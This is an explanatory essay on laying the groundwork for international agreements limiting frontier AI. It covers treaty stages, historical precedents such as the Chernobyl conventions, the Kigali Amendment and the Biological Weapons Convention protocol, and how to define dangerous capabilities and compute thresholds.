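# Preparing for international AI agreements before negotiations begin

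## How a treaty negotiation comes about

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Before bargaining begins, governments must decide that they want to talk, settle what the talks will cover and who will take part, and give their diplomats authority to negotiate. They also need a common vocabulary, facts that all sides accept, and some idea of how each would check on the others. No treaty yet limits the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and any that did would need the same preparation.

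An invented case shows what each stage demands. Two states, A and B, both have companies that build advanced AI models. A company makes such a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months until it performs well. Both governments worry about the largest runs and are considering whether to forbid any that use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Specialists abbreviate these operations to FLOP and call such a limit a compute threshold.

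### From first soundings to a treaty in force

In prenegotiation, states decide whether to negotiate, about what, with whom and under which rules. A minister in A asks whether a joint limit would serve the country better than carrying on alone, and someone quietly asks B the same question. *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring, 2007) explains that the choice of issues and participants is partly a matter of design. Before the climate talks, for example, governments had to choose between national targets and specific policies, and between covering all greenhouse gases and covering only carbon dioxide. A and B would have to decide whether their limit covers military models and further training of existing models, and whether to invite state C, which makes the chips. These decisions shape the eventual bargain, because a government can win concessions only from states that take part in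 the talks.

The next step is the negotiating mandate, a formal decision that authorises a body or delegation to negotiate. If A and B negotiate directly, each government instructs its own team. When many states take part, an existing international organisation often adopts the mandate. Gehring notes that this cuts costs, since the organisation already has translators, procedures and a forum for negotiating the terms of reference. However, states can disagree about which organisation to use. The Nordic countries spent about a decade taking the problem of cross-border air pollution from one organisation to another before they found a setting that produced a convention in 1979. For AI, the possible settings include the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

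During the negotiation, delegates work from a rolling text, a draft they revise each session, with square brackets around disputed words. A compute limit might read "[10²⁶] [10²⁷] operations" for months. In a two-party negotiation, either side can refuse to agree. Larger environmental conferences rely mostly on consensus, under which a state can block a decision by objecting, but silence counts as assent. A delegation that lacks the expertise to object in time therefore tends to end up with wording that others chose.

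Adoption fixes the form and content of the text. A and B must both agree to adopt it. At an international conference, adoption instead requires a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Once the states have also authenticated the text, none of them can change it alone.

A state that signs a treaty usually takes on no positive duties yet. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) calls this simple signature. The state must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If A signed and then, before ratifying, licensed a burst of runs at ten times the agreed limit, B would have grounds for a legal complaint, even though the limit was not yet in force. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign on their own authority. Anyone else needs "full powers",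 a document in which one of those three names the person and the treaty.

Ratification is the act by which a signatory finally consents to be bound by the treaty. People also use the word for the approval that a national constitution may require from a legislature, but a vote in A's parliament creates no obligation towards B until A hands over its instrument of ratification. The gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win that approval and pass the necessary laws. In A, private companies carry out the training runs, so A needs a statute that makes them report large runs and lets an official stop one. There is generally no deadline for ratification, so B could wait for years.

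A treaty becomes binding on its parties when it enters into force. A treaty between two states often enters into force when they exchange ratifications. One with many parties usually must first be ratified by a set number of states, and sometimes by particular states. Governments that want to act sooner can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, though a state can normally stop doing so at any time.

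Implementation follows and has no fixed end. A and B report their training runs, check each other's reports and argue about doubtful cases. They also have to keep the limit up to date. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same capability from fewer operations, so a threshold of 10²⁷ will gradually stop covering the kinds of systems that prompted it. By default an amendment needs the consent of every party, so the negotiators would do well to write an easier procedure into the original text. Environmental treaties often have one, along with procedures for taking account of new science and handling alleged breaches.

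### Why failure costs less before the talks

The political scientist William Zartman calls the earliest stage prenegotiation. By his definition, it begins when one party considers negotiating and tells the others so, and it ends when they agree to formal talks or one of them drops the idea ("Prenegotiation: Phases and Functions", in Janice Gross Stein's *Getting to the Table*, 1989).

*Negotiating in the Balkans* (Pantev, 2000) sets out the functions that Zartman gave to this phase. The parties exchange information, which lowers the risk of an unwelcome surprise. They work out what they would lose by making concessions, and what they would lose if the talks failed, while they are still free to leave. They look for signs that the other side will reciprocate concessions, since a government that expects nothing in return has little reason to start. They drop the unpromising options. They build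 support at home, which in A means winning over a legislature and the companies that would have to give up their largest runs. Each side also has an interest in helping the other's supporters. The parties may also begin to trust each other a little, for instance by suspending the disputed activity while they talk.

Stein compared five detailed cases and found a similar pattern. Prenegotiation identified the participants and set the outer limits of the talks, and in at least half the cases it also fixed the agenda. Even a rough agenda was useful, because it told the parties what would not be discussed. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, put more weight on the earlier step of defining the problem. He held that talks will fail unless the parties share some definition of it. This is a real risk for A and B. If A fears losing control of AI systems and B fears A's lead in building them,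 they do not yet agree on what problem the talks should address.

Scholars disagree about where prenegotiation starts. Raymond Cohen limited the term to contacts between parties that have already agreed to negotiate, because otherwise almost anything in the history of two countries might count. Zartman's definition starts earlier. Negotiators will also depend on work that even his definition leaves out, done by scientists who learn to measure a dangerous capability before any government is thinking about talks.

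Talks that are going to fail do less damage if they fail early, mostly because fewer commitments have been made. Suppose A's officials learn in a private meeting that B will never admit inspectors to its data centres. The talks can end before any leader has made a public promise, any parliament has voted or any company has cancelled a training run. If A learns this two years later at a summit, both leaders have to explain a public failure, and opponents of any agreement can cite it for years.

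Pantev claims that parties lose less by withdrawing at this stage, but only in "particular circumstances". That caution is sensible, because Stein observed that leaders sometimes see even negotiating as a high-risk option, and a leak can turn a private inquiry into a public offer. Five case studies can show what prenegotiation does, but not how much loss it prevents.

### Treaties, framework conventions and political commitments

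A and B must also choose whether their agreement will be legally binding. The legal test is whether the parties intended to create binding obligations, whatever the agreement's title. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, as the United Nations points out, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states aspirations.

A binding treaty with the limit written into it needs the most groundwork. The definition of a training run has to be exact enough for two legislatures to copy into law, each side needs a way to check that the other is complying, and both governments need the votes to ratify.

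A framework convention postpones part of this. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, describes the method: the parties agree on objectives, broad commitments and a system of governance, and leave the specific rules to later protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led in this way to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. A and B could set up a joint technical commission now and argue about the number afterwards. They would need a shared purpose and a procedure for adopting protocols, but they could do without an agreed threshold for the time being. (The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 also has "framework" in its title.)

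The drawback of gradual development is that it takes time. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, a paper on climate change, defends it as the most politically promising course but concedes that it may be too slow to prevent catastrophe. Critics have raised the same worry about AI. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, cites their example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Governments founded the agency in 1957, but it gained stronger verification powers only through the Additional Protocol of 1997. The review also lists the framework model among the aspects of an AI treaty that scholars have not yet studied properly.

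A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. The leaders of A and B could announce one tomorrow without ratification, provided they meant the same thing by it, and their successors could abandon it without breaking the law. Governments increasingly like this form. *International AI Institutions* notes a shift in American policy towards non-binding agreements, and *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* describes observers' "dismay and caution" at the decline of the traditional treaty. A first agreement on AI limits may well take this form. It would spare A and B most of the legal work, but they would need almost as much verification, because B would still want to know whether A was keeping its word.

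### Who would have to agree

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nearly all are built by private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, puts these two countries far ahead of all others and reports that together they outspend the rest of the world. It cites private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and a forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI investment in 2025. The two figures measure slightly different things, and spending has risen steeply since.

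A limit that both countries observed would therefore cover most of the runs that matter, even if few other states joined, but it would miss a large share of them if it left out either country. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for starting small. Only 25 states and the European Community signed it immediately, but Gehring notes that they included most of the major polluters.

Neither government looked willing when Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026. They thought Washington had no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it could regulate at home if it chose, and that Beijing could not accept verification that gave third parties access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They conclude that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is close to impossible for now, and recommend preparing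 for a crisis that might change the politics. The Chinese objection, as they describe it, is to verification that gives this kind of access, so a way of checking training runs that kept the weights secret would partly meet it. Technical work will not remove the American objection, which concerns political will.

### The groundwork

Before A and B opened formal talks, they would want most of the following in place:

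- definitions that mean the same thing in both capitals, including what counts as a single training run;
- technical facts that both sides accept about what models above the threshold can do;
- verification methods that someone has already tried out, and that do not expose company secrets;
- channels between officials who know one another, including one that works during an incident;
- draft text, so that the delegations do not start from a blank page;
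- crisis readiness, meaning a plan for what to propose if an accident suddenly makes leaders willing to act;
- legal authority at home to negotiate, to ratify and to make companies comply;
- a mandate that tells the negotiators what they may agree to.

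## Four agreements prepared in advance, and what became of them

Governments have done this kind of groundwork before, with mixed results. In 1986 they adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster, taking much of the wording from guidelines that experts had written earlier. They agreed to limit a family of refrigerant gases seven years after an amendment to do so had been drafted. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, studied a possible AI treaty for two years before negotiating one. A protocol for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons failed despite at least as much preparation as the others.

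### Chernobyl and the guidelines of 1984 and 1985

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started work on accident assistance four years before Chernobyl. In February 1982 its Board of Governors, made up of member states, asked for a group of experts, who met that summer and recommended a standard set of terms. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), they intended neighbouring countries to use the terms as a model for their own agreements, and a state in an emergency to agree to them on the spot with whoever was offering help. The terms were off-the-shelf text, an agreement drafted in advance and kept ready until governments want it. Experts from 22 countries settled the content in five days in April 1983, and the IAEA published it in January 1984 as INFCIRC/310, a non-binding "information circular".

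Another group met in May 1984 to consider when a state should warn its neighbours about an accident, and what it should tell them. Nineteen countries took part, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The group's recommendations became INFCIRC/321, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries, and Swedish technicians detected the fallout two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's Board ordered two agreements, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. IAEA staff wrote working drafts, and experts from 62 states negotiated over them in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted both conventions on 26 September. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October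 and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The assistance convention followed in February 1987. Each needed the consent of only three states to take effect, a threshold that Argentina's expert called worryingly low.

The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the texts negotiated in Vienna. Comparing them with the guidelines shows how much the negotiators reused.

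| Subject | Source in the guidelines | Place in the conventions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | 1985, paragraph 3.1 | Notification, article 1 | Nearly the same test, but only for listed facilities and activities |
| What to tell other states | 1985, paragraph 4.3.2 | Notification, article 5 | All seven original items, plus the assumed cause and the expected behaviour of the release |
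| Contact points on duty day and night | 1985, section 4.2 | Notification, article 7 | Very little |
| Who directs foreign helpers | 1984, section 2 | Assistance, article 3 | Very little |
| Who pays | 1984, section 5 | Assistance, article 7 | Free help comes first, with attention to poorer countries |
| Legal claims against helpers | 1984, section 6 | Assistance, article 10 | More detail, and a right to opt out |
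| Immunities and equipment | 1984, sections 7 and 8 | Assistance, article 8 | More detail, and a right to opt out |
| Ending the assistance | 1984, section 9 | Assistance, article 11 | Very little |
| Disputes | 1984, section 10 | Assistance, article 13 | A role for the International Court of Justice, and a right to opt out |
| Joint emergency planning | 1984, paragraph 3.3; 1985, chapter V | None | Absent |

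Some of the borrowing is almost word for word. The 1984 experts thought a state should report an actual or possible release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification convention repeats that phrase and adds "for another State". Neither the guidelines nor the convention defined the phrase. At the final meeting, the Swiss, Portuguese and Canadian experts objected to the lack of a definition. The Swiss pointed out that after Chernobyl, European governments had read the same international radiation limits in very different ways.

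The guidelines contained a more practical test, which the negotiators dropped. If a nuclear plant's emergency plan called for alerting authorities outside the site, and its emergency planning zone reached across a border, the neighbouring state was to be told immediately. During the Vienna talks, Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a similar rule, requiring a state to report any accident that made it take emergency measures for its own people. Other delegations rejected the proposal, but the Dutch expert decided to interpret article 1 this way anyway.

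The convention also omits joint planning between neighbours, which fills a whole chapter of the 1985 guidelines. Iran tried to insert a mention of it, but the American expert opposed even that. The guidelines would also have kept all exchanged information confidential, whereas the convention lets the recipient use it freely unless the sender provided it in confidence.

The guidelines did not help with the hardest question in Vienna, whether states had to report accidents with nuclear weapons. India, Argentina, France and several others wanted the duty to cover every nuclear accident. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. The compromise was a short new article under which states "may" report other accidents. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would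 do so voluntarily. India's expert complained of "congenital defects" in the result but did not block it.

The earlier guidelines made the drafting faster, but it was the accident that made countries willing to adopt a treaty at all. Australia's expert praised the "invaluable drafts" of the IAEA's staff, who had both sets of guidelines to work from, and the assistance convention mentions the guidelines in its preamble. The American expert recalled that the United States had put forward a proposal in 1981 and that the IAEA had then issued its two documents, but that other countries had not been ready to adopt such conventions until the last few months.

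### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers adopted them to replace the ozone-damaging chemicals that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. One common type, HFC-134a, has 1,430 times the warming effect of the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century.

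In 2009 two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed bringing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. In their proposal, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated in *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009), they described climate change as a threat to their existence. They argued that the protocol was making it worse, because industry switched to HFCs as each ozone-depleting chemical was removed. HFC use was growing by about 15 per cent a year.

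The United States, Canada and Mexico then submitted a complete legal text, which appears in UNEP's addendum of September 2009. The proposal would have put the limits in a new Article 2J and listed the gases in a new Annex F. Rich countries would begin in 2013 and cut their use in steps to 15 per cent of a baseline by 2033. Developing countries would reach the same level in 2043. The three governments left the baseline years, the percentages and most of the dates in square brackets.

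Much of this survived in the amendment that states adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It also has an Article 2J and an Annex F, and it too needed 20 ratifications to enter into force. The schedule is different. Rich countries must complete an 85 per cent cut by 2036, while most developing countries have until 2045 to make an 80 per cent cut. Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia, where some substitutes work less well, have until 2047 to reach 85 per cent.

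In between, the text was largely unused. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) recounts that the parties argued for several years over whether even to form a contact group, the smaller meeting in which they normally work through a proposal. Their annual meetings in 2012 and 2013 ended without agreement on an amendment. The sponsors had to keep changing the dates, and a later Micronesian version, which UNEP also circulated, had rich countries starting in 2017.

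The reluctant governments began to shift in 2015. In April India submitted its own proposal, which the Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy organisation, describes as the first time India had shown it was willing to accept a phase-down under the protocol. India wanted developing countries to freeze their use only in 2031, but the debate was now about timing. The 54 countries of the African group came out in support the same year, according to IGSD (2016), an institute that campaigned for the amendment. In November all the parties agreed in Dubai to work towards an amendment during 2016. The Paris climate agreement followed a month later, and speakers at Kigali cited it as evidence of political will.

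By July 2016 there were four rival texts, from North America, the island states, India and the European Union, which allowed the protocol's technical panel to estimate the cost of each. It estimated that the North American schedule for developing countries would avoid about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 and cost the protocol's fund $3.4–5.3 billion. India's would avoid 26 billion tonnes and cost $9.3–14.2 billion. The estimates gave delegates figures to debate, although Gulf and African states complained that the panel had left out some of the costs, and the European Union disputed several assumptions.

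The talks nearly failed in their last week. By Thursday night the contact group had adjourned without discussing several of the main disputes. More than 40 ministers attended, so negotiators could no longer stall by saying they had to consult their capitals, and much of the final package came out of private meetings on Friday. Lawyers wrote the treaty language while delegates were still settling its content, and the meeting adopted it at 6:54 on Saturday morning.

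After seven years, the negotiators had a draft whose structure they could keep, but they still had to write the contested clauses at the last minute. These included separate timetables for different groups of rich and developing countries, which the protocol had never had before. The amendment has held up well. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft anniversary briefing, reports that 173 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified it and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

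### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. In September 2019 its Committee of Ministers created the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, known as CAHAI, to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The committee had until the end of 2021 to finish.

In December 2020, CAHAI adopted a feasibility study that compared the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law with the protections in existing treaties. The study found that none of those treaties dealt specifically with AI, and recommended combining a binding instrument with non-binding guidance. A year later the committee finished a list of possible elements for the treaty, covering scope, principles, remedies for people harmed by AI systems, and a way of assessing a system's likely effects before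 use. CAHAI wanted the framework to apply to both public bodies and private companies, and to provide for a moratorium or ban on uses that posed an unacceptable risk.

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), a new body with authority to negotiate, took over in 2022 and first met that April. The European Union was not ready, because its member states did not authorise the European Commission to negotiate for them until November and were still arguing about their own AI Act. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe also took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Their participation gave the treaty a chance of reaching beyond Europe, and brought in governments that had done less to shape CAHAI's recommendations.

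The main dispute was over duties on private companies. The United States pressed for binding rules only for the public sector, while many European governments wanted the rules to cover companies as well. In the final text, the obligations apply to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address" the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures".

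The convention also gives security agencies more freedom. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence, as CAHAI had expected, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence. Research and development is mostly exempt. Each party must only assess whether it needs any bans.

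The general parts of CAHAI's work therefore lasted best. Its principles on transparency, accountability and equality are recognisable in the convention, and so are the duties to provide remedies and manage risks. CAI avoided a potentially long argument over how to define an AI system by relying on a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had updated in 2023.

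CAI finished drafting the convention in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. By mid-2025 the European Union and more than a dozen states had signed, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, but none had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members.

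The convention has an obvious weakness as a precedent for limits on frontier AI. It requires governments to protect people from harmful uses of AI but largely lets them decide how. It does not restrict how capable a model may be or how much computing power a company may use to train it, and parties report on their own performance. Preparation and two years of bargaining produced a text that many countries could sign, partly because negotiators removed much of what would have been hard to accept.

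### The protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. In September 1991 its parties set up a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to study possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Governments had recently begun to learn the size of the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, and UN inspectors were starting to investigate Iraq's.

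VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, and examined 21 measures. Some, such as monitoring scientific publications, declaring facilities and taking satellite images, required no access to a site. Others involved visits, interviews, sampling or permanent monitoring. The experts considered what each measure could detect, what it would cost and what it might reveal about legitimate work. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence that states were complying.

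A special conference in September 1994 accepted the report and created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument. The group began work in January 1995, again with Tóth in the chair. From July 1997 the delegates worked from a rolling text, which grew to hundreds of pages. They disagreed about which laboratories states should declare, how inspectors would get permission to investigate a suspected violation, and whether the protocol should loosen controls on exports of biological equipment. In March 2001 Tóth offered a compromise text of about 200 pages, without the brackets that mark disputed wording. It provided for annual declarations, randomly selected visits to declared sites, investigations on request and a new international organisation to run the system.

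On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support this text and that further changes to it would not help. The United States thought the protocol would not have made it easier to catch a violator and would have put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. The group worked by consensus and did not finish a text without the Americans. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned for a year.

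The American objections had some substance. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a weapon agent, and a violator could clean up a small laboratory before visitors arrived. Supporters answered that the protocol was never meant to provide certainty, and that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and harder to hide. VEREX had already examined much of this in 1993, including the danger to commercial secrets, but its mandate was technical. It could judge whether a measure might be useful, but it could not get governments to agree on how much intrusion they would accept in return. The American drug industry disliked routine visits, US agencies were divided throughout the 1990s, and the incoming Bush administration was sceptical of the whole approach.

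### Did preparation make the difference?

The durations in the following table are approximate, because it is partly a matter of judgement when preparation ended and negotiation began. This is especially true for HFCs, where the parties spent years arguing over whether to negotiate.

| Agreement | Preparation | Negotiation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions | 3 years (1982–85) | 4 weeks of talks, 4 months from mandate to adoption (1986) | Both adopted and in force within 10 months of the accident |
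| Kigali Amendment | 6½ years (2009–15) | 11 months (2015–16) | In force since 2019, with 173 parties |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2¼ years (2019–21) | 2 years (2022–24) | Adopted in a weaker form; no ratifications by mid-2025 |
| Biological weapons protocol | 3 years (1991–94) | 6½ years (1995–2001) | Rejected by the United States; never adopted |

Preparation time did not predict the outcome. The nuclear accident conventions and the biological weapons protocol each had about three years of preparation. The protocol's preparation was more thorough, as it included a dedicated study of verification and ended with a clear mandate.

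Even if all four cases suggested that preparation helps, they would not settle the question. Historians who study a successful treaty can trace its wording back to earlier documents, but they have less reason to look for guidelines that led nowhere, so successes tend to be overrepresented in lists of prepared agreements. Governments are also more likely to fund a feasibility study when many of them already want a treaty, and that existing support may then explain both the study and the treaty. Preparation can also fail to lead to a treaty, and governments can act without a negotiated one. The first decade of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, from 2014, produced expert reports but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced, eight days apart, the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating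 a text.

The 1986 conventions allow a closer test, because the same people negotiated many different clauses in the same four weeks. Clauses that earlier experts had drafted and that hurt nobody's interests, such as those on contact points and on ending assistance, went through nearly unchanged. The clauses on legal claims, immunities and disputes had also been drafted in advance, but some governments disliked them, and all three ended up with an opt-out. Argentina's expert objected that a stricken country would have to answer for damage that its helpers caused, and Luxembourg's expert objected that a state responsible for an accident could charge its victims for help. The experts had also drafted a clause on joint planning, which does not appear in the conventions. The negotiators wrote some other clauses, such as the list of tasks for the IAEA, without any model in the guidelines, and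 finished those in time as well.

On this evidence, shared interest explains more than preparation does. Almost every government wanted to hear about a foreign reactor accident, and those with nuclear industries wanted to calm a frightened public. The duties were also light, since a state had to report an accident but did not have to admit inspectors or close a reactor. The HFC case supports the same conclusion. The main elements of the text were available from 2009, but governments agreed only after India, the African group and others had changed their positions. Those changes were easier to make because substitutes were available for many uses, a fund already existed to help pay for them, and hot countries were given later deadlines.

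Preparation still affects negotiations, mostly by making them faster. Without the guidelines, the experts in Vienna would have had to work out from scratch who directs a foreign rescue team and what a warning should contain, while also arguing about nuclear weapons. They might have needed months more, and public pressure could have faded in that time. This is plausible but can't be tested.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, took almost five years to negotiate, although the final talks lasted only ten days. The American, British and Soviet governments began negotiating over a test ban in October 1958, after a conference of seismic experts that summer. They repeatedly failed to agree on inspections to check for underground explosions. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory,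 and the Soviet government would allow no more than three. The final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

The Moscow negotiators succeeded because they left out underground tests. They could do this quickly because the United States and Britain had put forward two drafts on the same day in August 1962, one banning all tests and the other banning them only in environments that needed no inspections on foreign soil. Moscow rejected both, but the narrower draft was available when Nikita Khrushchev changed his mind the following summer. The resulting treaty still allowed underground testing, which continued for decades. Officials preparing for talks between A and B could write a similar pair, with one draft that depends on inspectors entering data centres and another limited to what each side can check from outside.

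## Defining a dangerous capability in treaty terms

Both drafts would have to state exactly what they limit. "Dangerous AI" is too vague, because two officials could disagree about whether it covers the same model. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Countries have not yet agreed on either the baselines or the methods.

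Officials can apply a rule only if it states what it covers and sets a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which regulators compare a quantity with a set value and apply more scrutiny to anyone above it. Officials also need a way to measure the quantity, and the rule should name someone who may change the value as the technology develops.

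### Help with biological weapons, in four steps

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing biological weapons and obliges them to stop people on their territory from doing so. A newer worry is that an AI model could give amateurs know-how that used to take years of training. If A and B want a joint rule against this, they have several options for what the rule should cover.

| Object | Possible rule | Main difficulty |
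|---|---|---|
| Use | Nobody may use AI to develop a biological weapon | Governments can rarely see what people ask a model |
| Model | Nobody may release a model that gives amateurs substantial help | Testers must agree on what counts as substantial |
| Training run | Nobody may exceed a set number of operations without a licence | The number has no direct link to biology |
| Computing site | Owners must register large clusters of AI chips and admit monitors | Monitors may learn where the chips are without learning what they do |
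| Research | Nobody may train models on certain data about dangerous viruses | Vaccine researchers need much of the same data |

A ban on use would be the easiest to agree on. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered such a ban at a UN meeting in September 2026 as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support. But it would change little, because it largely repeats the 1972 convention.

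Limits on training are harder to agree, but they take effect before the dangerous thing exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why that matters. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a handful. Once other states know that the model exists, its owner may have no way to convince them that every copy is gone. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, an American non-profit that wants to halt the most advanced AI development.)

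Suppose A and B choose the model as their object anyway, because the model gives the help. To turn "substantial help" into a threshold, they have to settle who receives the help, what those people could do without it, which parts of the work count, and how much better they must do with the model. A might propose that a model exceeds the threshold if biology graduates who use it for eight weeks complete a set of laboratory tasks at twice the rate of graduates who have only the internet. B might reply that its own graduates have more laboratory experience, so the same model could exceed the threshold in one country but not in the other.

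The third step is measurement, and the result can depend on the choice of test. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. A treaty based on that test might well have classified o3 as having a dangerous capability.

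*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points the other way. In that trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to tell whether a model had doubled the rate. Neither study's result describes today's models, which are much stronger than the ones tested. But A and B would still have to decide which kind of test counts, and the more realistic kind is slow and expensive.

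Finally, someone has to keep the rule current. The laboratory tasks will become outdated, and so will the comparison group, since "only the internet" now includes free AI models. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers the related problem of when the parties to a limit on training should relax it, and finds that conditions that track the real risk more accurately are generally harder to verify. A and B face the same trade-off each time they revise their test.

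### Compute thresholds

Counting arithmetic operations avoids most of these arguments. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, and an inspector can compare it with the chips and electricity at a site. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, therefore needs:

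6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Whether a rule would cover this model depends on the threshold it sets. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this model falls below the threshold. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set a threshold for an outright ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other four leave the figure open. Of the four that set one, only the strictest, a draft from MIRI, would ban this model on the basis of its training compute.

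The calculation is also more complicated in practice. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula has to count only the active ones. Developers also train a model further after the main run, and they use other models to generate its training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the computing used to generate this data. If A followed the Commission and B did not, a company in B could report a much lower figure for the same work.

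A bigger problem is that better training methods quickly make a fixed cap less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. If *g* is 3, for illustration, matching the example model two years later would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ / 3², or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A company could then train an equally capable model without exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

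Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several. One gives a gain of 3.22 times a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, with the effect of better hardware removed. Another covers training. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the cheapest model to reach each level on a broad index of capability, suggests a much higher rate.

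The following table applies these rates to the example model.

| Gain per year | Basis | FLOP needed after two years | Time until it fits under a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 32 months |
| 2.7× | Language models, 2012–23 | 8.7 × 10²³ | 22 months |
| 3× | Illustration | 7.0 × 10²³ | 20 months |
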